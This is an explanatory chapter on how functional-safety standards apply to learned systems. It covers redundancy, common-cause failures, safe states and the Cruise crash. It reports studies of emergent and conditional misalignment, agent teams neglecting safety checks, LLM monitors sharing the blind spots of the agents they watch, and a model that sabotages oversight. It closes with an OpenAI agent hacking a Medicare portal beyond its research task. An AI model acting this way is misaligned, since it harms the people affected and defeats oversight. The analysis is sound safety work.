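IEC 61508 calls for an impact analysis before anyone modifies safety software. If a programmer changes the time limit in a self-test, the analysis lists the modules that use this limit, and at the lower integrity levels the team mostly needs to retest only those. But retraining a network can change every weight. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that nobody can analyse the impact of retraining in fine detail, so the team has to revalidate the whole learned system each time.

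Data added for one hazard can therefore weaken the protection against another, as TR 5469 warns. This is tolerable if the team has a test for each hazard. A team with 20 hazards and a set of stored images for each can rerun all 20 tests after adding pictures of gloves, and find out whether the network has got worse at detecting bare hands. But the tests won't reveal damage in a place nobody thought to test, and experiments with language models have produced such damage.

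### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes but no warning about them. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

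Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They then put 44 test questions to each fine-tuned model and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, and the correct ones did not. When a user asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to let them through.

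Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can also make it give misaligned answers in others. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts from outside those fields, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many components. They found one component that is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its initial training text. Training it on bad advice about brakes makes it more likely to imitate a bad character, which also affects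 its answers about money. If they are right, the bad car advice and the suggestions of bank robbery depend on the same component, so engineers could not have put a protective measure around only one of them.

Some findings suggest that this problem may be limited. About 120 examples of correct code were enough to reverse the effect in the model trained on insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that documents written by people, including stories about villains and domination, do not reliably cause the effect, although artificial questions and answers based on those documents do. Ordinary training data also contain mostly good examples. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and five of the six resulting models showed negligible misalignment.

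However, mixing harmless examples into the training data can hide the fault without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, the figure rose to 22.3%, although the questions still had nothing to do with programming. Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly every time, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

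Dubiński and colleagues also took a model that had learned only insecure code and tried to repair it by training it further on 10,000 examples of good chat. The usual tests then found almost nothing wrong. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The repair was a large improvement, but a team relying on the usual tests would have concluded that the hazard was gone.

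We can learn little from these experiments about how badly the camera over a press could go wrong, because its network can only answer "hand" or "no hand" and has no characters to imitate. The experiments do show how far a change can spread when all behaviours depend on the same weights. TR 5469 restates this part of the assumption, since it acknowledges that engineers cannot test each measure separately.

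### Splitting a requirement between two channels

ISO 26262 lets a team divide an ASIL D requirement between two elements that each meet only ASIL B, provided they are sufficiently independent. This is called ASIL decomposition. Under IEC 61508, two independent elements can similarly be rated one level higher together than either would be alone.

Suppose the camera over the press misses 1 hand in 1,000. The manufacturer adds a second camera with its own network, equally good, and the press stops if either detects a hand. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss is

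1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that brings down both. With *p* for the failure probability of one channel and *β* for the common share, the chance is

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008

The common causes account for almost all of the result:

| How the second camera fails | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 1 in 1,000,000 |
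| 10% of failures have a common cause | about 1 in 10,000 |
| On half of the hands the first one misses | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding more cameras does not help much if the common causes affect all of them. Three independent cameras would all miss 1 hand in a billion, but with common causes the figure stays at about 1 in 10,000. Each level of IEC 61508 represents a factor of ten, so a pair of cameras just about justifies the one extra level that the standard allows if 10% of each camera's failures have common causes. If the second camera fails on half of the first one's failures, the pair is only twice as good as a single camera, which does not justify an extra level.

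Decomposition also saves a great deal of testing. By the zero-failure rule, showing that one camera misses fewer than 1 hand in 1,000 takes about 3,000 hands without a miss, while showing directly that the pair misses fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million. A manufacturer who tests each camera on 3,000 hands and multiplies the results relies on the cameras failing independently to reach the 1 in 1,000,000 figure.

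### Why separate development is not enough

The base standards are explicit about the need for independence. They require engineers to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, heat or a bad batch of parts, and Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a scoring sheet for estimating the share of hardware failures that have a common cause. For a pair of sensors, the estimate lies between 1% and 10%. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that duplicates improve reliability in hardware because parts wear out independently, and that this does not automatically carry over to design faults in software.

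The standards implicitly assume that these searches for common causes cover the right places. Two networks on separate computers, with separate power supplies and no shared code, can pass every check for a common cause and still both fail to detect the same glove.

This can happen even if nothing connects the networks at all. Suppose each one misses 1 dark glove in 10 and never misses any other hand, and dark gloves make up 1% of hands. Each network then misses 1 hand in 1,000. For any particular dark glove, let the two results be as independent as two dice. The chance that both miss a hand is

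1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

This is a hundred times worse than 1 in 1,000,000. Eckhardt and Lee gave the general rule in 1985. If *θ* is the chance that a separately developed program fails on a given input, the chance that two such programs both fail is

(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Hard conditions also invalidated the pedestrian detector's missed-frames calculation, which assumed that misses were independent.

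### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, has several teams write the same program and takes a vote on the programs' outputs. Its supporters assumed that the teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

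Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of those cases too.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but occasionally give different results when numbers are rounded. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the possible orders of the points. The programmers made the same mistakes without copying from one another because they all found the same parts of the problem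 difficult.

The same data also show that duplication helped. An average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while both programs in a pair failed on about 13, averaged over all possible pairs. Multiplying the individual failure rates, which assumes independence, gives about 0.4, too low by a factor of more than 30. Even so, a pair was about 50 times less likely to fail than a single program.

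Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

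Interest in N-version programming later faded outside safety-critical work, partly because *N* programs cost about *N* times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Programs from one language model, or from several trained on much the same text, may well have more faults in common than the students' programs did, because the students had different teachers.

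### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Collection of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
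|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose, not how often both were wrong, so they are not common-cause shares. The choice matters in a vote, where a wrong answer can win if models agree on it but different wrong answers cancel out. It makes no difference for the press, because every model that misses a hand gives the same wrong answer.

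*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got 160 of them wrong. Even if each model had been right only half the time, the expected number of such questions would have been practically zero if the models had failed independently. Errors in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong at once, may explain a few of the 160, but probably not all of them.

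Newer models still seem to fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, since weak models can outvote a strong one even when their errors are independent. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and voting could not identify which one.

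### Teams in which everyone checks less

A checker may also become less careful because other checkers exist. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1960s as diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found it in AI agents.

They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. The team's manager split the job into eight parts, one for each coder. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, an often fatal reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and sending everyone else home at $500 each would average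 $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict from one task how a team will do on another.

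Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it. In a statistical comparison across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender. It also relies on the judgement of another Claude model, which read the transcripts knowing how each run had turned out but had to support every finding with a quotation.

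Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing each other and review by the manager, each with and without an emphasis on safety. None of these reliably closed the gap. Adding a reviewer need not help. If one reviewer working alone misses 1 fault in 100, and two reviewers who know about each other each miss 1 in 10, the two together still miss 1 in 100, even if their misses are independent.

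Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, worked much better, especially when combined with written safety requirements. ISO 26262 already requires human projects to appoint a safety manager. The experiments covered only Claude models and jobs with two goals that could not both be met, so the size of the gap in ordinary work is unknown.

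### What TR 5469 accepts as independence

TR 5469 lists N-version programming among its redundancy methods for neural networks. It describes the method as training several models independently, so that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". Knight and Leveson rejected this assumption in 1986, but TR 5469 presents it as a property of the method.

It does recommend combining redundancy with diversity and lists ways to achieve this:

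- different teams
- separate labelling rules
- different formulations of the problem
- different training data
- different hardware
- different sensors
- different methods of self-checking
- different kinds of AI

A manufacturer who did all of this would have a far better pair of cameras than one who bought two of the same. But Knight and Leveson's programmers were separate people at separate universities, and they still made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. Different teams can also work from the same hazard analysis. If it omits people pushing bicycles, neither team will collect pictures of them, however different their data are otherwise. Two teams may also download and fine-tune the same pretrained network, or fill gaps in their data from the same public collection. The list doesn't mention any of this. The committee also doesn't say how many of the measures are enough, or how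 much any of them reduces the common share. It notes that there are many ways to measure diversity and asks whether they are useful for choosing networks, but doesn't answer.

For the safety argument, the committee accepts an analytical case that the networks have no common-cause failures. The manufacturer should support this case with test results and simulation.

Simulation can put an upper limit on how often something happens, though it can't show that it never does. If two networks never miss the same hand in 3 million representative simulated demands, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that they miss together less than once in a million demands, and a computer can run that many simulations in a reasonable time. Making the demands representative is difficult because the simulator draws only the gloves, lighting and postures that somebody put into it, probably the same people who specified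 the training data. If they forgot a condition, both networks may fail under it and the simulation will never show it. Elsewhere in TR 5469, the committee asks for evidence that simulated scenes match real ones, but that evidence can only cover scenes that somebody simulated.

There also isn't enough time to test for stricter targets. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at the failure rates aviation requires. Showing by testing that two channels almost never fail together requires testing the pair for as long as if it were a single system, so splitting the system into channels saves no testing time.

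TR 5469 treats the assumption inconsistently. In its advice on comparing two versions of a system, the committee says that engineers must assess the versions' independence carefully, and that comparing networks trained on the same data will probably not reveal missing scenarios. It also asks for a justification of independence when one AI component monitors another. But the committee carries the original assumption over in its entry on N-version programming.

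### Better ways to separate channels

Using different sensors is the most convincing item on the committee's list. A light curtain next to the camera detects a hand in a glove of any colour, because any hand breaks the beam. A car's radar can measure the distance to a pedestrian whom the camera cannot see against a low sun. The sensors' weaknesses have different physical causes, which engineers can study separately. The sensors still share some weaknesses, since a tarpaulin can cover both and a lorry can hide the pedestrian from both. Three cameras of one type, as in the hypothetical runway system of Paul and colleagues, offer much less protection, because fog affects them all.

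Morikawa and Matsubara consider three or more redundant learned components, each with different inputs or with a different model, data and development team. They suggest that a simultaneous failure of all of them might count as a "safe fault", ISO 26262's term for a fault that needs no further measures. This is reasonable for hardware, because three independent breakdowns at once are extremely rare. The argument would depend entirely on independence if applied to learned components, and Morikawa and Matsubara do name independence as a condition.

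They also describe a simpler arrangement that needs no error rate for the network. A conventional monitor checks the network's result and intervenes if it is dangerous. The monitor is independent of the network and developed to the full integrity level, so the network no longer has to be safety-related. On the press, this means keeping the light curtain and using the camera only to reduce unnecessary stops, for example by slowing the press before a hand reaches the beam.

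TR 5469 calls a monitor that restricts the output in this way a safety cage. It works where engineers can specify the limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance. The committee warns that simple limits can be so tight that the network ends up behaving like the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the network. Some dangerous outputs also look normal. If a network reports that a press is empty when a hand is in it, the same report would be correct most of the day, and only something else that can detect hands can catch the error. Deciding what the machine should do after a monitor detects a fault is a separate problem.

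If two learned channels are unavoidable, the manufacturer can measure how much their failures overlap. Suppose each network misses 100 of the 100,000 hands in a test set, and 20 of those misses are shared. The pair then misses 1 hand in 5,000. That is only five times better than one network, but the manufacturer can claim this improvement without assuming independence.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this kind for language models. It builds on an older formula:

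*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 94%, then *k* is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67, and both are wrong on 7% of questions instead of the expected 1%. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They applied it to a range of language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found this.

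A measured overlap holds only for the mix of inputs in the test. In the example with dark gloves, both networks miss 1 hand in 10,000. If the factory changes its supplier and dark gloves rise from 1% of hands to 30%, both miss 3 in 1,000. The miss rate rises 30-fold for each network and for the pair, so the second camera offers no protection against the change.

### When one model checks another

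Developers increasingly use one language model to grade the answers of another or to watch for dangerous actions by an agent. The grader or monitor is then a second channel. The rate at which dangerous actions get through is

(how often the agent acts dangerously) × (the share of *those* actions that the monitor misses)

The rate of undetected dangerous actions always equals the rate at which the agent acts dangerously multiplied by the fraction of those actions that the monitor misses. It is a mistake to replace that fraction with the monitor's average miss rate on some other test set. Suppose the agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses 1% of the dangerous actions in a standard test. Multiplying these gives one undetected dangerous action in 100,000 tasks. But if the agent acts dangerously because it misunderstood a command, and the monitor misunderstands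 the same command, the monitor may miss half of these actions, which would make the rate 1 in 2,000.

Experiments with graders show the same effect. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from a larger Llama model by Meta, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, against 41% for the small Qwen model). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the models' accuracy.

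Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. Judges underrate stronger models because they reject right answers to questions they would get wrong. Underrating matters more as models improve, because people who can no longer check a model's work themselves may have only a weaker model to check it. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the errors of each combination of model and judge against known answers, which is sound advice for questions that have them.

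Taking the monitor from a different company would probably help little, because the company made a difference of only 2 to 7 percentage points in Kim and colleagues' data. Conventional checks are more promising here as well. A rule that blocks every command to delete files outside the project folder will sometimes prevent legitimate deletions, but it doesn't share the agent's misjudgments about which files are unimportant.

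Training can make the overlap worse. If a developer rewards a model whenever the monitor finds nothing wrong, training reinforces both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the monitor misses. The remaining failures are the ones this monitor is worst at detecting, so the miss rate measured before training no longer applies.

The two halves of the assumption can also fail together. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, yet it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. If a developer used such a model both to write code and to review it, a fault in the programming training data would affect both roles, and the developer's usual test would show nothing wrong with either.

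## The assumption that a safe state exists and a person can take over

A monitor that detects a fault helps only if there is something safe to do next. On the metal-stamping press, the controller can cut the power and apply the brake, which puts the press in a safe state. IEC 61508's definition of a safety function assumes that such a state exists. When a machine can't reach one, engineers often rely on a person to take over, such as a driver who steers to the roadside after a tyre bursts.

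### When a shutdown works

Shutting equipment down protects people under four conditions:

- something can detect the danger
- it does so early enough to act
- the engineers know which state is safe
- the equipment can reach that state from wherever it happens to be

A press with a light curtain normally meets all four conditions, but some older presses fail the last one. Once their clutch engages, the die completes its stroke whatever the controller does, so US workplace rules forbid relying on light curtains on these presses.

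Engineers who follow IEC 61508 specify the safe state and response time of each safety function, but it is easier to overlook that the chosen state has to be safe in every situation in which the function may act. A stationary press with its power off is safe at any hour, whereas a stationary car is safe in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway at night. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. A note to the definition in IEC 61508 covers equipment that is in a safe state only while something keeps controlling it. When the safe state depends on the situation, however, something has to recognise which situation the equipment is in, and on the road that is usually a job for learned components.

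### How a driver lowers the requirement

ISO 26262 openly gives credit for a person's reaction through its controllability rating. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 that at least 90% could, and C3 that fewer could. For hazards that can kill, the rating combines with exposure as follows:

| How often the situation arises | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rarely (E1) | QM | QM | ASIL A |
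| Rarely (E2) | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| Fairly often (E3) | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| Very often (E4) | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

The driver is in effect a second protective channel. If 1 driver in 100 fails to cope instead of 1 in 10, the part that may break can be rated one level lower.

Suppose a car's brakes lose their power assistance. The driver can still stop by pressing the pedal much harder, so analysts might rate the hazard's controllability C1 and assign the part ASIL B. A company then buys the car and replaces the driver with its own driving computer. If that computer cannot press the pedal harder, nobody can control the failure, and the ratings become C3 and ASIL D. The target for dangerous hardware failures falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, although the part is unchanged and still documented as ASIL B.

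Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that a company automating a vehicle may have no practical way to find out where the carmaker took credit for a driver's intervention. The company doesn't have access to the carmaker's safety analysis. The assumed interventions they list, some of which they have experienced themselves, include pumping the brakes manually when the anti-lock system fails on a slick surface, finding the way after debris has smashed the windscreen, and stopping by starlight when the headlights fail. If the carmaker won't share its analysis, they recommend examining each vehicle component for failures the computer would have to handle. They also recommend treating every defect reported on comparable cars as possible, including a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel.

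Removing the driver doesn't always make a hazard worse. A computer can correct the steering after a burst tyre faster than a person can, and a laser sensor works without headlights. The company can therefore argue for keeping the lower rating. But the computer's reaction then becomes a safety function, and somebody has to show that it is dependable enough.

### The Cruise crash

After a collision, Cruise's robotaxis either stopped in place or pulled over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The industry calls the stopped condition that such a manoeuvre aims for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be objectively minimal, since the definition only requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

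On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car with nobody aboard was approaching. The consulting firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in an appendix to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The woman landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. If the car had braked at that instant, it would have just avoided her, but it began to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour (30 km/h). It ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

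Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

The car drove on because its software misjudged the woman's position and classified the impact as a side collision, to which it responded by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting the spot as a stopping place. The car stopped because her body held back one of the wheels, and a simple conventional check that compared wheel speeds detected a problem with the car's motion. Nobody had designed that check to detect a person, but without it, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

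According to Koopman, the investigators identified no hardware or software failure. In ISO 21448 terms, the function that was supposed to make the car safe after a collision had a functional insufficiency.

No person could have taken over in time. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after any collision it detects, a car should wait briefly for such assistance, even if it blocks a lane. This rule doesn't require anyone to foresee a pedestrian flying off a Nissan, which some Cruise employees called an "insane hypothetical". The car only has to detect that it has hit something that may be a person. Cruise's software had enough information to do that, since after a collision it treated everything that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

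Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a total of a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is about 5% to 40%, so road testing on that scale would probably not have revealed the fault. Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car stationary.

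The people who could have responded also learned of the dragging late or not at all. The remote assistants had seen the car pull over, but Cruise first classed the crash as minor. Its engineers reported the dragging internally only at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about it by the time Cruise met its regulators that day. Cruise later acknowledged that nobody pointed out the dragging to the regulators, although staff had played, or tried to play, a video that showed it.

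### Redefining safety

Cruise had reasons to want its cars to clear the road. San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis getting in their way, a count that later rose to 74. In another incident, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and robotaxis stopped on a street that had nothing to do with the event. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged designers to make cars move off quickly after a collision.

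*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses these cases to argue that the standards define safety too narrowly. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine because it stopped in a situation it could not handle has not malfunctioned or hit anyone, so the analysis omits the fire crew's delay. Human drivers used to deal with such conflicts themselves, and they also decided when the weather was too bad to drive.

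Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which would be low overall risk. Another might require the car to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software calculates. They would also drop the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a driverless car can end up outside its intended conditions, for example in a sudden downpour, and then has to detect this and respond acceptably.

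This last change is the most convincing part of the proposal, because a safety case that ends at the edge of the operational design domain omits the moments when a fallback matters most. The constraints are harder to use. Koopman and Widen accept that future court decisions may add to them, so an assessor could never confirm that a list was complete. Constraints can also conflict. If a car has just hit someone and a fire engine is approaching, one rule requires the car to move and another requires it to stay. In the Cruise case the order of priority is obvious, but somebody would have had to write it down beforehand.

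### The supervisor designs in TR 5469

The Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of TR 5469 describes several ways to supervise a learned component, each with warnings from the committee.

One fallback is a conventional backup that is less capable but safe, such as a simpler controller or switching off the power. A monitor decides when to switch to it, for instance because the input looks unlike the training data. The committee warns that simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. For example, every pixel in a picture of an unfamiliar glove has an ordinary brightness, and only the combination is new. The network's own confidence is not a reliable guide either, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A more sensitive monitor causes more false alarms. If it rejects 1 normal image in 1,000 at 30 images a second, it stops the press 108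 times an hour, which is often enough that someone will soon disconnect the monitor.

Another design lets the network act freely within safe limits and overrides it when it reaches them. The committee warns that the limits can be so tight that the network becomes pointless, and that limits on a controller's output are usually unsuitable for equipment that takes time to respond.

The third is a human supervisor who approves decisions or steps in, perhaps with the help of a simulation that shows where each option would lead. TR 5469 cautions that this sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a car is driving very slowly and carefully because of black ice, and the driver takes over because they don't know about the ice.

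A person may also have too little time to take over. Exponent assumed that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 to 42 metres in that time, before the brakes begin to act. People who supervise dependable machines also have almost nothing to do. If a system needs help once in 10,000 hours, someone who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will have to act about once every five years. The safety driver in Uber's Tempe crash was looking at a phone. Human approval is more credible where decisions are few and slow, as with the Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to a pilot.

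The committee restates the assumption that a person can take over, because it openly doubts that human supervision is always enough. It also restates the condition that the safe state must be reachable, by asking designers to make sure that inertia cannot carry the equipment into danger after the backup takes control. But in the backup and envelope designs, it still assumes that a safe action exists. Equipment without one would have to rely on another architecture in TR 5469, in which redundant networks vote on the output. This architecture can keep working when one network fails, but not when most fail together.

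### Where engineers can compute the safe region

The case for supervisors is strongest when physics determines what is safe. Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot towards a rack. The robot is *d* metres away and moving at speed *v*, its brakes slow it by *a* metres per second every second, and they take *τ* seconds to engage. It can still stop in time as long as

*d* − *vτ* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0

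At 2 metres per second, with *a* = 2 and *τ* = 0.1, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. A speed limit of 2 metres per second would not be enough to prevent a collision, because a robot moving at that speed 1 metre from the rack would obey the limit and still hit the rack. The committee objects to limits on the output alone for this reason.

A supervisor can instead calculate the left side of the formula many times a second and brake just before it reaches zero. During full braking, the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate as the gap to the rack, so the robot never leaves the safe region. Mathematicians call such a region invariant, and TR 5469 recommends using barrier functions to find it. The supervisor needs only a few lines of code, which people can specify, review and test with conventional methods, and it prevents the collision however badly the network drives.

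The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. On a wet floor that halves the robot's deceleration, a robot that starts to brake at 1.2 metres hits the rack at about 1.4 metres per second. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot needs to start braking at about 3 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy aisle. In TR 5469's warehouse example, the distance *d* comes from a neural network, so an error in the network becomes an error in the supervisor. A separate laser scanner would be a better source.

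The safe action can be a maneuver instead of a stop. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to fly into the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This works because the terrain doesn't move and engineers know how tightly an F-16 can climb. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate a safe maneuver for a car when a pedestrian has disappeared from its sensors.

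### Safe states for frontier models

A chatbot can refuse a request much as a press can cut its power, but a refusal is a safe state only for some of the hazardous events for which IEC 61508 would require a safety function to be defined. It is the right response to a request for help with a nerve agent, but not to a parent whose child has just swallowed a battery. A refusal also achieves a safe state without maintaining it, unless the developer suspends the account. A press stays off until somebody resets it, whereas a user can reword a refused request and send it again a few seconds later.

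Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and deletes each batch from the old one after copying it. If an operator stops it in the middle, each database has half the customers and neither is usable. Database engineers solved a narrower form of this problem with transactions, in which either every step takes effect or none does. An operator can similarly let the agent work on a copy and switch over at the end, but this doesn't work for actions that affect anything outside the copy, such as payments and emails. The robot's supervisor checks at every moment whether the robot can still stop in time. The equivalent check for an agent is whether the operator can still undo everything it has done, and somebody has to design the task so that this remains possible throughout.

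A developer can also withdraw a whole model. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o and went back to an earlier version, which served as the conventional backup. Withdrawal prevents further answers but does not recall the code or advice the model has already produced. It can also create new hazards for customers. A hospital that uses the model to pick out urgent messages from patients, for example, needs its own fallback.

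Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't even withdraw the model. Anyone may have a copy, and further training can remove the model's refusals. Hosting companies can stop offering the model, and software makers can fix the weaknesses it might help attackers exploit, but these measures only limit the harm, because copies remain available. The developer's last chance to reach a safe state is before publication. A developer who plans to fix problems after release is wrongly assuming that a safe state will still be within reach.

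### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

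OpenAI reported that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting interface. The agent read parts of program files and settings and left a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how long the response took:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
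|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff there see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

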